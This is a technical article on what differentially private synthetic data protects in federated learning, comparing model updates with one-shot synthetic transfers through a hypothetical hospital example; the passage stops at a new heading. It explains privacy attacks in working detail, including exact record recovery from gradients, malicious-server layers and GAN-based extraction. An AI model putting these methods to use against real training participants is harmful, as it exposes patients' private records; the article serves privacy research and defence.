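# What differentially private synthetic data does and does not protect in collaborative learning

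## What clients share, who sees it, and what can be inferred

Collaborative learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several clients, such as hospitals, companies or individual phones, keep to themselves. Each client computes something from its own records and sends the result out, usually to a central server that combines the contributions into a shared model. The most common form is federated learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced its name and its standard algorithm.

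Clients keep their raw records, but what they share is derived from those records and contains information about them. Some methods therefore have clients contribute to a set of synthetic data, artificial records that resemble the real ones. The more careful methods do this under differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output. How well this protects a client depends on what the client shares, who sees it, and what they are trying to learn, such as one patient's diagnosis or the number of patients with that diagnosis.

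Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patient records, one per patient. Of the patients, 600 have a stigmatized disease, and the hospital wants to keep both their names and the number of cases private. It also wants to train a diagnostic model with nine other hospitals, which together hold another 18,000 records.

### One round of federated averaging

In Federated Averaging, McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, the server holds the current model as a long list of numbers, the weights $w_t$. A round runs as follows.

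1. The server picks some of the clients. With phones it takes only devices that are idle, plugged in and on an unmetered connection. With ten hospitals it can take all ten.
2. It sends them the current weights $w_t$.
3. Each client trains the model on its own records. It splits them into batches, computes the gradient for each batch (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and moves the weights a small step the other way. With batches of 50 and five passes over the data, the hospital takes 5 × 2,000 / 50 = 200 steps.
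4. Each client $k$ sends back its changed weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference from $w_t$ is its model update.
5. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of records $n_k$ out of the total $n$:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The hospital holds 2,000 of the 20,000 records, so its model counts for a tenth. The server then starts the next round from $w_{t+1}$.

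*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives a typical range for phones of 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each. A single phone will probably take part only once, but hospitals take part repeatedly, so an observer can see many updates computed from the same 2,000 records.

McMahan and colleagues argued that this arrangement improves privacy because an update cannot contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. But they noted in a footnote that if the model's input is a list of the words that occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Later work has mostly supported the concern in that footnote. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, find leakage in the finished model, in the individual updates,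 and in the sequence of global models. From that sequence, an observer can tell, for instance, when records with a certain property first entered the training data.

Secure aggregation is a partial remedy. This cryptographic protocol shows the server only the sum of the clients' contributions. *SoK*, a review of ways to combine cryptography with DP (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), describes the common masking version. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks like noise on its own, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. The protocol hides who contributed what, but not what can be inferred from the sum. It also protects less when few clients take part. If there are only two hospitals, either can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

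### A one-shot transfer of synthetic data

One-shot methods limit the exchange to a single round. Many rely on synthetic data, and *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, treats generating it as a core part of the workflow. The methods differ in who generates the data. *One-Shot Federated Learning with Classifier-Free Diffusion Models* (2025) covers some in which each client distils its data into a synthetic set and sends that. In others, the client sends a trained classifier or part of a generator, and the server generates the synthetic records.

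Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, describe FedKT-CSD, a method for images with built-in DP. Every client receives the same publicly available autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a short vector (128 numbers by default) and a decoder network that turns such a vector back into an image. The client runs each of its images through the encoder once, with no training. It then clips the vectors, scaling any vector longer than a fixed length R down to length R, to limit the influence of any single image.

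For each class of image, the client sends only the number of images, the sum of their vectors and the sum of the vectors' outer products, which the server later uses to recover how the vectors spread. For ten classes this is about 330 kilobytes, compared with about 45 megabytes for sending a modest image classifier once. Secure aggregation gives the server the totals over all clients, and the server adds Gaussian noise to the two sums but not to the count. It uses the noisy sums to compute a mean and spread for each class, samples any number of new vectors from the resulting Gaussian distribution, and decodes them into images. The shared model trains only on these images.

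In this method, the hospital never makes a synthetic record, and noise is added only after the server has the exact totals. The DP guarantee therefore protects patients against anyone who sees only the noisy results, but not against the server. If our hospital were the only one with images in some class, the total for that class would be its own exact sum. Other designs require less trust in the server. The hospital can generate the synthetic records itself, with noise, and send only those, but then the noise has to hide one patient among 2,000 instead of among 20,000. Alternatively, each client can add a portion of the noise before secure aggregation, so that the sum is already noisy when the server first sees it.

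### Who sees what

Security researchers classify attackers by how they behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. A malicious party may also break the protocol by tampering with messages or submitting specially crafted data. The table shows what each kind of observer gets.

| Observer | Sees in federated averaging | Sees in a one-shot synthetic-data transfer | Can also do if malicious |
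|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Each chosen client's update in every round, and every version of the global model; with secure aggregation, only the sum of the updates | Each client's synthetic records or statistics, once; with secure aggregation, only the totals | Send clients a doctored model in the next round; in a one-shot transfer, leave out noise it had promised to add |
| Other clients | The global model in each round they join | The finished model, or the synthetic dataset if the server passes it on | Send crafted updates that draw out more about the others; with a single round, they must do so blind |
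| Eavesdropper on the network | Everything the server receives if the connection has no encryption; otherwise who sends, when and how much | The same, for one message per client | Alter messages, unless the connection checks them |
| User of the final model | The weights if the operator hands them out ("white-box" access); otherwise only the model's answers ("black-box") | The same, plus the synthetic dataset if the operator publishes it | Little more, since training is over |

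Protection against one party may not work against another. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a system with strong guarantees against a malicious analyst may have none against a malicious server. Parties can also pool what they know. If the other nine hospitals combine their contributions, they can subtract them from any exact total to get our hospital's contribution.

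Moving to one round limits the attacker considerably, mainly by removing the chance to watch the model change or to react to the results of the previous round. However, McMahan and colleagues could say that the server can discard updates once it has applied them, because they have no further use. People make synthetic datasets to keep, reuse and share, so every later recipient can learn whatever the dataset reveals.

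### What an attacker may want to learn

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) brings the scattered definitions of privacy attacks on machine learning into one framework, which describes each attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the training. The simplest is **membership inference**, deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The challenger draws a training set, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from that set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker then guesses which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time, so Salem and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as twice the success rate minus one. An attacker who guesses correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

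How much membership reveals depends on the dataset. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of several hospitals that train a model on patients with one particular disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in that training data also learns the person's diagnosis. The same would be true if our hospital trained a model only on its 600 affected patients. If it trained on all 2,000, membership would reveal only that someone had been a patient there.

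**Attribute inference** means filling in the unknown fields of a record that the attacker partly knows. An employer might know a patient's age, postcode and date of admission and want the diagnosis. Because 70% of the hospital's patients do not have the disease, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 70% of the time without using any model. Salem and colleagues correct for this baseline by dividing the attacker's gain over it by the largest possible gain. An attacker who is right 85% of the time therefore scores (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, or half the largest possible gain.

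In **reconstruction**, the attacker recovers whole records, or close copies of them, such as a patient's scan. One form is gradient inversion, which searches for inputs that would have produced the model update the attacker saw. In the strictest version of reconstruction, the attacker already has every training record except one and tries to recover the last. Few real attackers know this much, but a method that withstands this attack should also withstand weaker ones.

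In **property inference**, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the dataset as a whole rather than about any individual. In the formal game, the training data come from one of two populations, say one in which 10% of patients have the disease and one in which 30% do, and the attacker has to tell from the model which it was. For our hospital, the secret is that 600 of its 2,000 patients have the disease. An insurer or a newspaper could use that figure without learning any patient's name. Salem and colleagues also mention a benign use, in which an auditor checks whether a training set under-represents some group.

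The last goal, **source inference**, applies only when there are several clients. The attacker already knows that a record was in the pooled training data and wants to know which client holds it. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines the task as working out the probability that the record belongs to client $k$, given that client's local model. The method in *Source Inference Attacks* (2023) runs the record through each client's model and picks the client whose model makes the smallest error on it. If all the models do equally well, the attacker can only guess, with a one in ten chance of being right for our ten hospitals. If one of the ten is a clinic that treats only the stigmatised disease, linking a patient to that clinic reveals the diagnosis. The attack needs each client's own model. The server normally sees these models in federated averaging, but secure aggregation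 hides them.

Preventing an attacker from achieving one of these goals does not always prevent the others. Salem and colleagues compared membership inference, attribute inference, property inference, reconstruction, and a fifth task, telling apart two models whose training sets differ in one record. For every ordered pair, they either proved that protection against the first also protects against the second, or built an example that is safe against the first but highly vulnerable to the second.

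### Differential privacy, its neighbours and its units

That fifth task is the one on which differential privacy rests. Take a randomised procedure M, and two datasets D and D′ that are neighbours, meaning that they differ in one unit. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

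The inequality holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. For synthetic data, M is the generating process and its output is the dataset that the client or server releases, as the practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains. The guarantee therefore applies to the process, and nobody can tell whether a synthetic dataset is differentially private by inspecting the dataset alone.

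The privacy budget ε sets the strength of the guarantee. Leaving δ aside, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10, the default in Hoefler and colleagues' experiments. The formal limit at ε = 10 is therefore very loose. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails. Capano and colleagues give the usual advice to keep it far below one divided by the number of records, which is 0.0005 for 2,000 records. The common choice of 0.00001 meets that condition.

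A differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *unit of privacy* as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets", following *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Under NIST's *unbounded differential privacy*, two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing one person's data turns one into the other, so the neighbours of our hospital's 2,000-patient dataset have 1,999 or 2,001 patients. Under its *bounded differential privacy*, one person's data change and the size stays at 2,000, so a mechanism may publish the size without noise. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* relates the two definitions by treating a changed record as one deletion and one addition. A guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record (with δ = 0) therefore becomes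 2ε for replacing one.

Hoefler and colleagues use a narrower definition than either. In FedKT-CSD, a neighbour is formed by swapping one record for another *of the same class*, so the number of records in each class never changes, and the method treats these counts as public. If the classes are "has the disease" and "does not", every neighbour of our hospital's dataset has exactly 600 patients in the first class and 1,400 in the second. A procedure that published the number 600 could therefore fully satisfy this definition. Hoefler and colleagues state this choice openly and outline ways to protect class membership and add noise to the counts, but someone who reads only "ε = 10" in a summary would not know that the definition is restricted in this way.

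The unit of protection can also be larger than a record. Record-level DP hides a change to one entry. If a patient had ten entries from ten visits, the guarantee at its stated ε would cover one visit, not the patient. In our hospital each patient has one record, so the two guarantees are the same. Under client-level DP, neighbouring collections differ by all of one client's data. When the client is a phone, this protects its owner, which is why the federated learning literature often calls it "user-level". When the client is a hospital, the guarantee has to cover the presence or absence of all 2,000 patients at once, and with it the figure of 600. This is much harder to meet, particularly with only ten clients, because removing one removes a tenth of the data. Of the 22 works that Capano and colleagues reviewed, only 27% protect users; the others protect records.

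DP is attractive for synthetic data because anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the original data, keeps the same guarantee. This property is called post-processing. In FedKT-CSD the noisy sums are the private output, so computing means and spreads, drawing vectors, decoding any number of images and training any number of models use no further privacy budget. A second release from the original data does use more. Under the simplest accounting rule the ε values add up, so two releases at ε = 5 have a total ε of 10. Federated averaging with DP goes back to the data in every round, while a one-shot transfer uses it once.

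## Sending synthetic data instead of model updates

The argument for sending synthetic data is that model updates can reveal a lot about the records used to compute them. A hospital computes each update from its records, and the server knows almost everything else about the calculation, including the model and its starting weights. The server receives a new update every round, and a dishonest participant can influence the next one. A hospital that sends one synthetic dataset and nothing else gives an attacker no updates to work backwards from and no later round to influence. The benefit depends on how well attacks on updates work.

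### Running a gradient backwards

In gradient inversion, the server knows the weights θ that it sent out and the gradient $g^*$ that came back, but not the record behind it. It starts with a dummy record, often an image of random noise, and computes the gradient that this dummy would have produced. It compares the two gradients, changes the dummy a little so that the difference shrinks, and repeats this thousands of times. Formally, it searches for

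$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\, g^*\big) + \lambda\,\omega(x)$$

Here L is the model's error, d measures the distance between two gradients, ω penalises implausible records, such as images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The label y usually comes from a separate calculation. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that this objective has hardly changed since its introduction, although many variants exist.

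In one case the server needs no search at all. Suppose the model begins with a fully connected layer, as models for tabular records often do. Each neuron in that layer multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a bias, so that z = w·x + b. Let c be the rate at which the error changes as z changes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c$$

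The client sends both the weight gradient and the bias gradient, and dividing the first by the second gives the input x. For example, a hospital might encode a 54-year-old smoker with a blood-test value of 0.3 as (0.54, 1, 0.3). If the bias gradient is −0.2, the weight gradient is (−0.108, −0.2, −0.06), and the server recovers the patient's exact record by dividing the weight gradient by −0.2.

With two patients in the batch, the server receives only the sum of their contributions. Suppose the second patient's record is (0.30, 0, 0.8), with c = −0.3. The sums are then (−0.198, −0.2, −0.3) and −0.5, and dividing by −0.5 gives (0.396, 0.4, 0.6), which matches neither patient's record.

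This blending protects less than it seems to, because many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever z is negative. A record that leaves such a neuron at zero adds nothing to its gradient. If some other neuron responds only to the first patient, the division there gives that patient's record exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this attack. Once the server has the first patient's record, it can compute that patient's contribution to every other neuron and subtract it, and each record recovered this way may expose another. In the example, the subtraction leaves (−0.09, 0, −0.24) and −0.3 at the blended neuron, and the division now gives the second patient's record.

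Before subtracting anything, the server must determine whether a candidate is a real record or a blend of several patients' records. It also needs the label, which in a diagnostic model is the diagnosis. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use one test for both. The server runs the candidate through its copy of the model with every possible label and looks for one that reproduces the bias gradient the client sent. If the candidate is a blend, no label reproduces that gradient.

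In a test on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and random starting weights, a server that only observed recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, and a complete batch of 64 tabular records. In 2021, *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* had put the limit of known attacks at batches of 100.

### Longer training and dishonest servers

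Our hospital trains in batches of 50, well within that range, but it sends the total change in the weights after 200 steps, not the gradient of one batch. The weights change at every step, so the simple division no longer applies.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps by running the gradient-matching search on small photographs and scoring each reconstruction by its structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. The best score was 0.53 when the server knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and could re-run the training exactly. It was 0.45 when the server had to guess those settings, and 0.23 when the server treated the whole update as a single gradient.

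Other ordinary features of training also make it harder to reconstruct images from gradients. Under simplifying assumptions, Guo, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. In their tests, attacking a single image on a 50-layer network was less successful than attacking 64 images on an 18-layer one. A well-trained model is harder to attack than an untrained one because different images produce similar gradients. Secure aggregation should help in the same way as a large batch, because a server that sees only the sum over ten hospitals has to separate ten times as many records.

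All of this assumes that the server sends out an honest model. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier surveys for concentrating on honest-but-curious servers, although malicious ones do far more damage. In the Robbing the Fed attack, the server inserts an extra layer at the front of the model. Every neuron measures the same quantity, such as an image's brightness, but each has a different cutoff. If only one image's brightness falls between two neighbouring cutoffs, that image activates the neuron with the lower cutoff but not the one with the higher. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's removes every brighter image and leaves only this one, which the division can then recover. With 1,000 such neurons, Guo, Wang and colleagues recovered at least 60 of 64 images exactly, even when all 64 were in one batch.

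Secure aggregation does not reliably stop such a server. In the attack LOKI, which *ARES* (2026) describes as an extension of the same idea, the server gives each client a differently configured model so that the clients' gradients stay separate in the sum. Clients can defend themselves by inspecting the model they receive. Guo, Wang and colleagues consider these attacks impractical because the changes are easy to spot, but that is true only if someone checks. Some changes are also smaller than an extra layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjust mainly the biases of an existing layer and recover more than 90% of batches of several hundred on many datasets.

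### What evaluations in realistic settings find

Evaluations since 2025 have mostly lowered estimates of the danger, at least for images. Guo, Wang and colleagues found the plain gradient-matching search practical but weak. They also found that some of the more impressive pictures in this literature owe little to the client's data. These come from attacks in which the server searches only among images that a pretrained generator can produce. When the researchers replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the generator still produced plausible images of the right kind, because it had the label.

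Valadi and colleagues gave an honest-but-curious server nearly every advantage: one image per update, a known label, and no dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. They attacked five modern image classifiers at their usual resolution and recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T. The attack also failed on three object detectors when clients trained them in the usual way. Small design choices had a large effect. Two versions of the same 18-layer network, identical in size, differed only in whether normalisation came before or after each convolution, and the attack succeeded only on the version with normalisation before.

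These results do not contradict Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's, because Valadi and colleagues left out exact methods like the division above, attackers with a generator trained on similar data, malicious servers, and data other than images. Research on attacks has also continued. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) presents face photographs reconstructed when clients train only small matrices added to a vision transformer. In that setting, Guo, Wang and colleagues had succeeded with low-resolution images but failed with larger ones. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, find that the attacker does not need to know the batch size, since a moderate overestimate generally does not weaken the attack. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists work on text and on leakage that accumulates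 over several rounds.

The uncertainty has affected at least one real project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that a project assesses its specific risks. The pilot used tabular records, which Valadi and colleagues did not test. For our hospital, the danger depends heavily on the model. If the hospital trains a large image network for 200 steps per round, an honest-but-curious server will probably recover very little, but if it sends single-batch gradients from a small network on tabular records,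 the server may recover most of the batch.

### A participant who steers the training

An ordinary participant, not just the server, can be the attacker. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes such an attack using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator judges them. The generator improves by learning what the discriminator accepts. The discriminator normally trains on real images, but this attacker has none of the victim's. The attacker instead uses the shared model as the discriminator, because every participant receives that model and it is learning to recognise the victim's images. The steps below assume a victim who holds classes a and b and an attacker who claims to hold b and c.

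1. Everyone trains normally until the shared model is reasonably accurate.
2. The attacker downloads the model and trains a generator to produce images that the model assigns to class a.
3. The attacker labels these fakes as class c, trains on them along with its own data, and uploads the result.
4. The victim downloads the new model, which now confuses its real images of a with the fakes labelled c. Training on its own data corrects this, and in doing so puts finer detail about a into the next update.
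5. The attacker returns to step 2 with a better discriminator.

Hitaj and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and on 400 photographs of 40 people. In one test, each of 40 honest participants held one person's photographs, and a 41st participant with no data generated a recognisable likeness of a victim's face. The attack still worked when participants added record-level DP noise to the parameters they shared. However, the privacy budgets were extremely loose, with an ε of 10 or 100 *for each parameter*, and Hitaj and colleagues concede that this noise may have had little effect. At an ε of 0.01 per parameter the generator failed, but the shared model also failed to learn.

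Loose privacy budgets explain only part of this. Record-level DP hides whether a particular photograph was in the training set, but the attacker instead generates a new photograph, which looks like Alice because all the victim's photographs show her. Removing any one of them would hardly change what the model has learned about her face, so noise large enough to hide one photograph can leave the face visible. The guarantee does extend to groups of records, but its ε grows with the size of the group, and for hundreds of photographs of the same person it limits very little.

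It is less clear whether this amounts to a breach. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) argue that the generated images resemble the training images only when everything in the class looks alike, as with digits or one person's face. When they ran a GAN against a model that classifies faces by gender, it produced a generic female face that did not reveal whether any particular woman was in the data. They also note that the attack assumes one participant holds the entire class, and they know of no real deployment where this is true. This second objection is weaker for hospitals, because one clinic may well hold all the cases of a rare disease.

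Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023), in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, repeated the attack under federated averaging, where the server averages the attacker's contribution with everyone else's. With ten clients, the size of our hospital's group, all taking part in every round, the attacker needed 20 rounds to produce recognisable images, which is a short training run. With 100 clients it needed 393, and with 200 it failed, apparently because averaging diluted the fakes too much. The attack also did badly on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that vary widely within each class. With DP noise at a stated ε of 0.1, the images were still recognisable. At 0.004 they were not, but the shared model's accuracy was 91.65%, compared with 98.5% under Huang and colleagues' own defence.

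### Properties unrelated to the task

Melis and colleagues accept that a useful model has to reveal what its classes look like. They use their attack to infer facts about a participant's data that are unrelated to what the model is being trained to do.

The attacker is again a participant, and needs some data of its own with and without the property in question, such as faces with and without glasses. In each round it computes the updates that batches of each kind would produce on the current shared model, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart. It then takes the change in the shared model since the last round, subtracts its own contribution, and runs the classifier on what remains, which comes from the other participants.

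Melis and colleagues measure the attack by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. With two participants and a model for recognising gender, the attack identified batches of photographs of Black people with an AUC of 1.0, although race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data. Across 16 pairs of task and property, the AUC was at least 0.91. The attack could also tell whether a particular person appeared in a batch when half of the photographs showed other people, with an AUC above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. It inferred the reviewed doctor's specialty almost perfectly from a model that scored online reviews of healthcare providers.

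The attacker could also tell when a person's data was added by comparing rounds. In one test, a new participant joined at round 250 with photographs of a particular person, and the attacker's score for that person jumped from about 0 to almost 1.

The simplest attack needed no classifier. Much as McMahan and colleagues had warned, a text model's updates show which words were in the batch, so the attacker can check whether a given review could have been in it. For batches of 32 healthcare reviews, 92% of the reviews the attacker flagged were in the data, and it missed none that were. Batches of 512 contained so many words that the 92% figure fell to 62%.

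When participants shared only 10% of their updates, the AUC for inferring where the writers of a set of texts came from was still 0.84, down from 0.93. Dropout made the attack stronger. Record-level DP limits membership inference but does not prevent property inference, because a property belongs to many records. Client-level DP would in theory limit both attacks, but when Melis and colleagues tried it with up to 30 participants, the model never converged. They think it needs thousands of participants.

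The attack has limits. On the face data, its AUC was still about 0.8 with 12 participants but fell as more joined. When Melis and colleagues tested it on federated averaging with three and five participants, it detected two of the faces they tried and missed two others. With several honest participants, the attacker may learn that someone's data has the property without learning whose. But ten hospitals are few enough for most of these results to apply, and the hospitals may well know enough about one another to guess which one holds the records.

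### What a single transfer removes

If each hospital sends one dataset once, each of these attacks lacks something it needs. Gradient inversion has no gradient to match or divide. Melis and colleagues' classifier has no updates to compare, and without successive rounds an attacker cannot tell when a property appeared. The GAN attacker needs the victim to train again after the fakes have entered the model, which never happens. A malicious server cannot plant a layer in a model that clients will train on private data. In FedKT-CSD, Hoefler and colleagues' method, clients receive only the public autoencoder, so a suspicious hospital could compare its copy with the published one.

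*Towards One-shot Federated Learning* warns that attackers can reconstruct training data from model parameters even if clients share them only once. The method in *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* (2026) uses a similar process to create synthetic training images. It relies on model inversion, which began as an attack for reconstructing private inputs. Hoefler and colleagues say that individual records can leak from trained parameters, generator weights, and distilled data.

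The last item on that list matters most here, because the data that a client sends in place of an update is itself the result of a calculation on private records. FedKT-CSD shows how directly those records can come through if nobody adds noise. For each class, a hospital's contribution includes the sum m of its images' vectors and the sum M of their outer products. If the hospital has one image in a class, m *is* that image's vector, and the public decoder turns it back into a close copy of the scan. If it has two, with vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, then

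$$M - \tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,m^{\top} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_1 - z_2)(z_1 - z_2)^{\top}$$

This gives the difference between the two vectors, up to its sign, and together with their sum m it determines both vectors exactly. With three or more images, the two sums no longer determine the individual vectors. The two-image case is the same as that of the neuron that responds to a single patient, except that the hospital has sent statistics instead of a gradient. Secure aggregation hides a class this small only if other hospitals also have images in it.

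Hitaj and colleagues' attacker used many rounds of deception to obtain artificial images that resemble a victim's class. A synthetic dataset already consists of such images, with labels. If all the images in a class come from one person, or from one hospital's patients, anyone who receives the dataset gets a likeness of that person or those patients without an attack.

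## Whether being synthetic is protection enough

Many methods that send synthetic data add no noise to it. The reasoning is that no real patient's record leaves the hospital and no synthetic patient corresponds to a single real one, so there is nobody to identify and noise would only make the data worse for training. *Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) traces this view through research papers, legal scholarship and the marketing of companies that sell synthetic data. One of those companies, MOSTLY AI, promises "no one-to-one relation between original and synthetic data".

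The same reasoning applies to distilled data, a small set of artificial examples optimised to train a model nearly as well as the full dataset would. It also applies to encoded data, which is real records scrambled so that a model can still learn from them but a person cannot read them.

### Privacy for free

*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) makes the most careful case for distilled data, which it calls condensed data. Its setting is close to our hospital's. A data holder sends an honest-but-curious server a small synthetic set S in place of its real dataset T, and the server can inspect both S and the model it trains on S.

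The method they concentrate on is distribution matching. It starts from a few placeholder images, either real ones or random noise, and passes them and the real images through randomly initialised neural networks ψ. It then adjusts the placeholders until the two sets have nearly the same average output:

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_\psi \left\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\psi(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\psi(s)\right\|^2$$

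If ψ is linear, this has an exact solution. Each placeholder $s_i$ ends up at

$$s_i^* = s_i + \bar{x} - \bar{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average real image and $\bar{s}$ the average placeholder. If the placeholders began as noise, the real images affect the result only through their average. When our hospital condenses 2,000 scans into 20, each patient's scan has a weight of 1/2,000 in that average, so removing one patient barely moves the synthetic scans.

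To extend their proof from the synthetic scans to the model trained on them, Dong and colleagues assume that the probability of training producing a given set of weights falls exponentially with the total error. Under that assumption, removing one record changes the distribution of trained models by order |S|/|T|, which here is some constant times 20/2,000, or 0.01. The proof does not cover records that served as placeholders.

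The experiments matched the theory. On CIFAR-10, with a synthetic set 1% the size of the original, a simple membership attack had an advantage of 64.2% against the records used as placeholders. When the placeholders began as noise, the advantage was 1.06% ± 1.20%. A stronger attack, LiRA, did no better than guessing. In LiRA, the attacker trains many models, half with the record in question and half without, and checks which half the target model resembles.

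Dong and colleagues also converted LiRA's success rate into an "empirical" privacy budget of 2.30. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, models trained on their condensed data reached 81 to 86% accuracy. Models trained on data from two generators with real DP guarantees, at ε of 2 or 10, reached 50 to 60%, and those trained on data from a third reached 70.9%.

### The reply

The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A few months later, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that the award-winning paper contained no significant evidence of a privacy benefit.

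Carlini and colleagues object mainly to how the baseline was measured. Dong and colleagues compared condensation with training on a random 1% of the real images, and reported an attack advantage of 92.8% against this baseline. But they measured that advantage only on the chosen images and an equal number of others, whereas they measured condensation initialized from noise on the whole pool. When Carlini and colleagues measured the baseline on the whole pool too, the advantage was 1.6%, statistically indistinguishable from condensation's 1.06%.

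Such an average can be close to zero even when some patients have lost all their privacy. Suppose our hospital publishes the real records of 40 of its 2,000 patients, and an attacker has to tell those 2,000 patients from 2,000 strangers. The attacker recognises the 40 and answers "not a patient" for everyone else. The attacker is then right 2,040 times out of 4,000, an advantage of 2%.

The empirical ε has a similar weakness. An attack can prove that the true ε is at least some value, but not that it is no higher. Carlini and colleagues point out that an empirical ε of 0.2 over a whole dataset is compatible with complete exposure of an identifiable tenth of it. To test a bad case, they built two versions of CIFAR-10 that were identical except that class zero had one image in the first and two in the second. They condensed each version many times, trained models on the results, and could always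 tell which version a model came from. Hoefler and colleagues' statistics, without their noise, also fail when a class has only one or two members.

They had two objections to the theory. The first was that the case Dong and colleagues analysed is not the one that worked in their experiments. If the placeholders are real images, their average is already close to $\bar{x}$, so the formula returns them almost unchanged. If they are noise, the formula returns noise shifted by the average image, which is no use for training a classifier. The second was that the assumption about how training arrives at its weights is, in effect, a standard DP mechanism, so the proof assumes much of what it is meant to show.

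Condensation also sacrificed accuracy, reaching 59% on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary models exceed 96%. Carlini and colleagues trained the same small network with DP-SGD, the usual way to train under differential privacy, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum. The network reached 61% with a proven ε of 8, and earlier work with other networks had reached 64 to 66% at an ε of 2.

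### InstaHide

Encoding has a shorter history. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed in *InstaHide* that hospitals and other data holders disguise each training image before using it or sending it to a server. Each time the client uses a private image, it blends it with a new random selection of other images, typically one more private image and some from a large public collection, and then flips the sign of each pixel at random. The encoded image looks like coloured static, yet a model can learn from it with little loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues did not claim that the method was as strong as ordinary encryption, but they argued that undoing the disguise would require solving a hard computational problem. They published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge.

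In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images. Flipping pixel signs at random hides only the signs, so they first took the absolute value of every pixel. They then trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings contain the same private image, and used it to group the encodings by source. Each group held about 50 different blends of one image, so they could recover that image by solving a system of noisy linear equations. Blending in more images made the attack stronger. An attacker who has the public images often needs only a single encoding.

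They also proved that for any encoding that lets a model learn something worthwhile, an attacker can choose two datasets that differ in one record and tell their encodings apart slightly more often than chance. The attacker's guaranteed advantage is only of order 1/n for n records, so the theorem rules out perfect secrecy but does not rule out a limited guarantee such as DP.

### Synthetic training data against DP training

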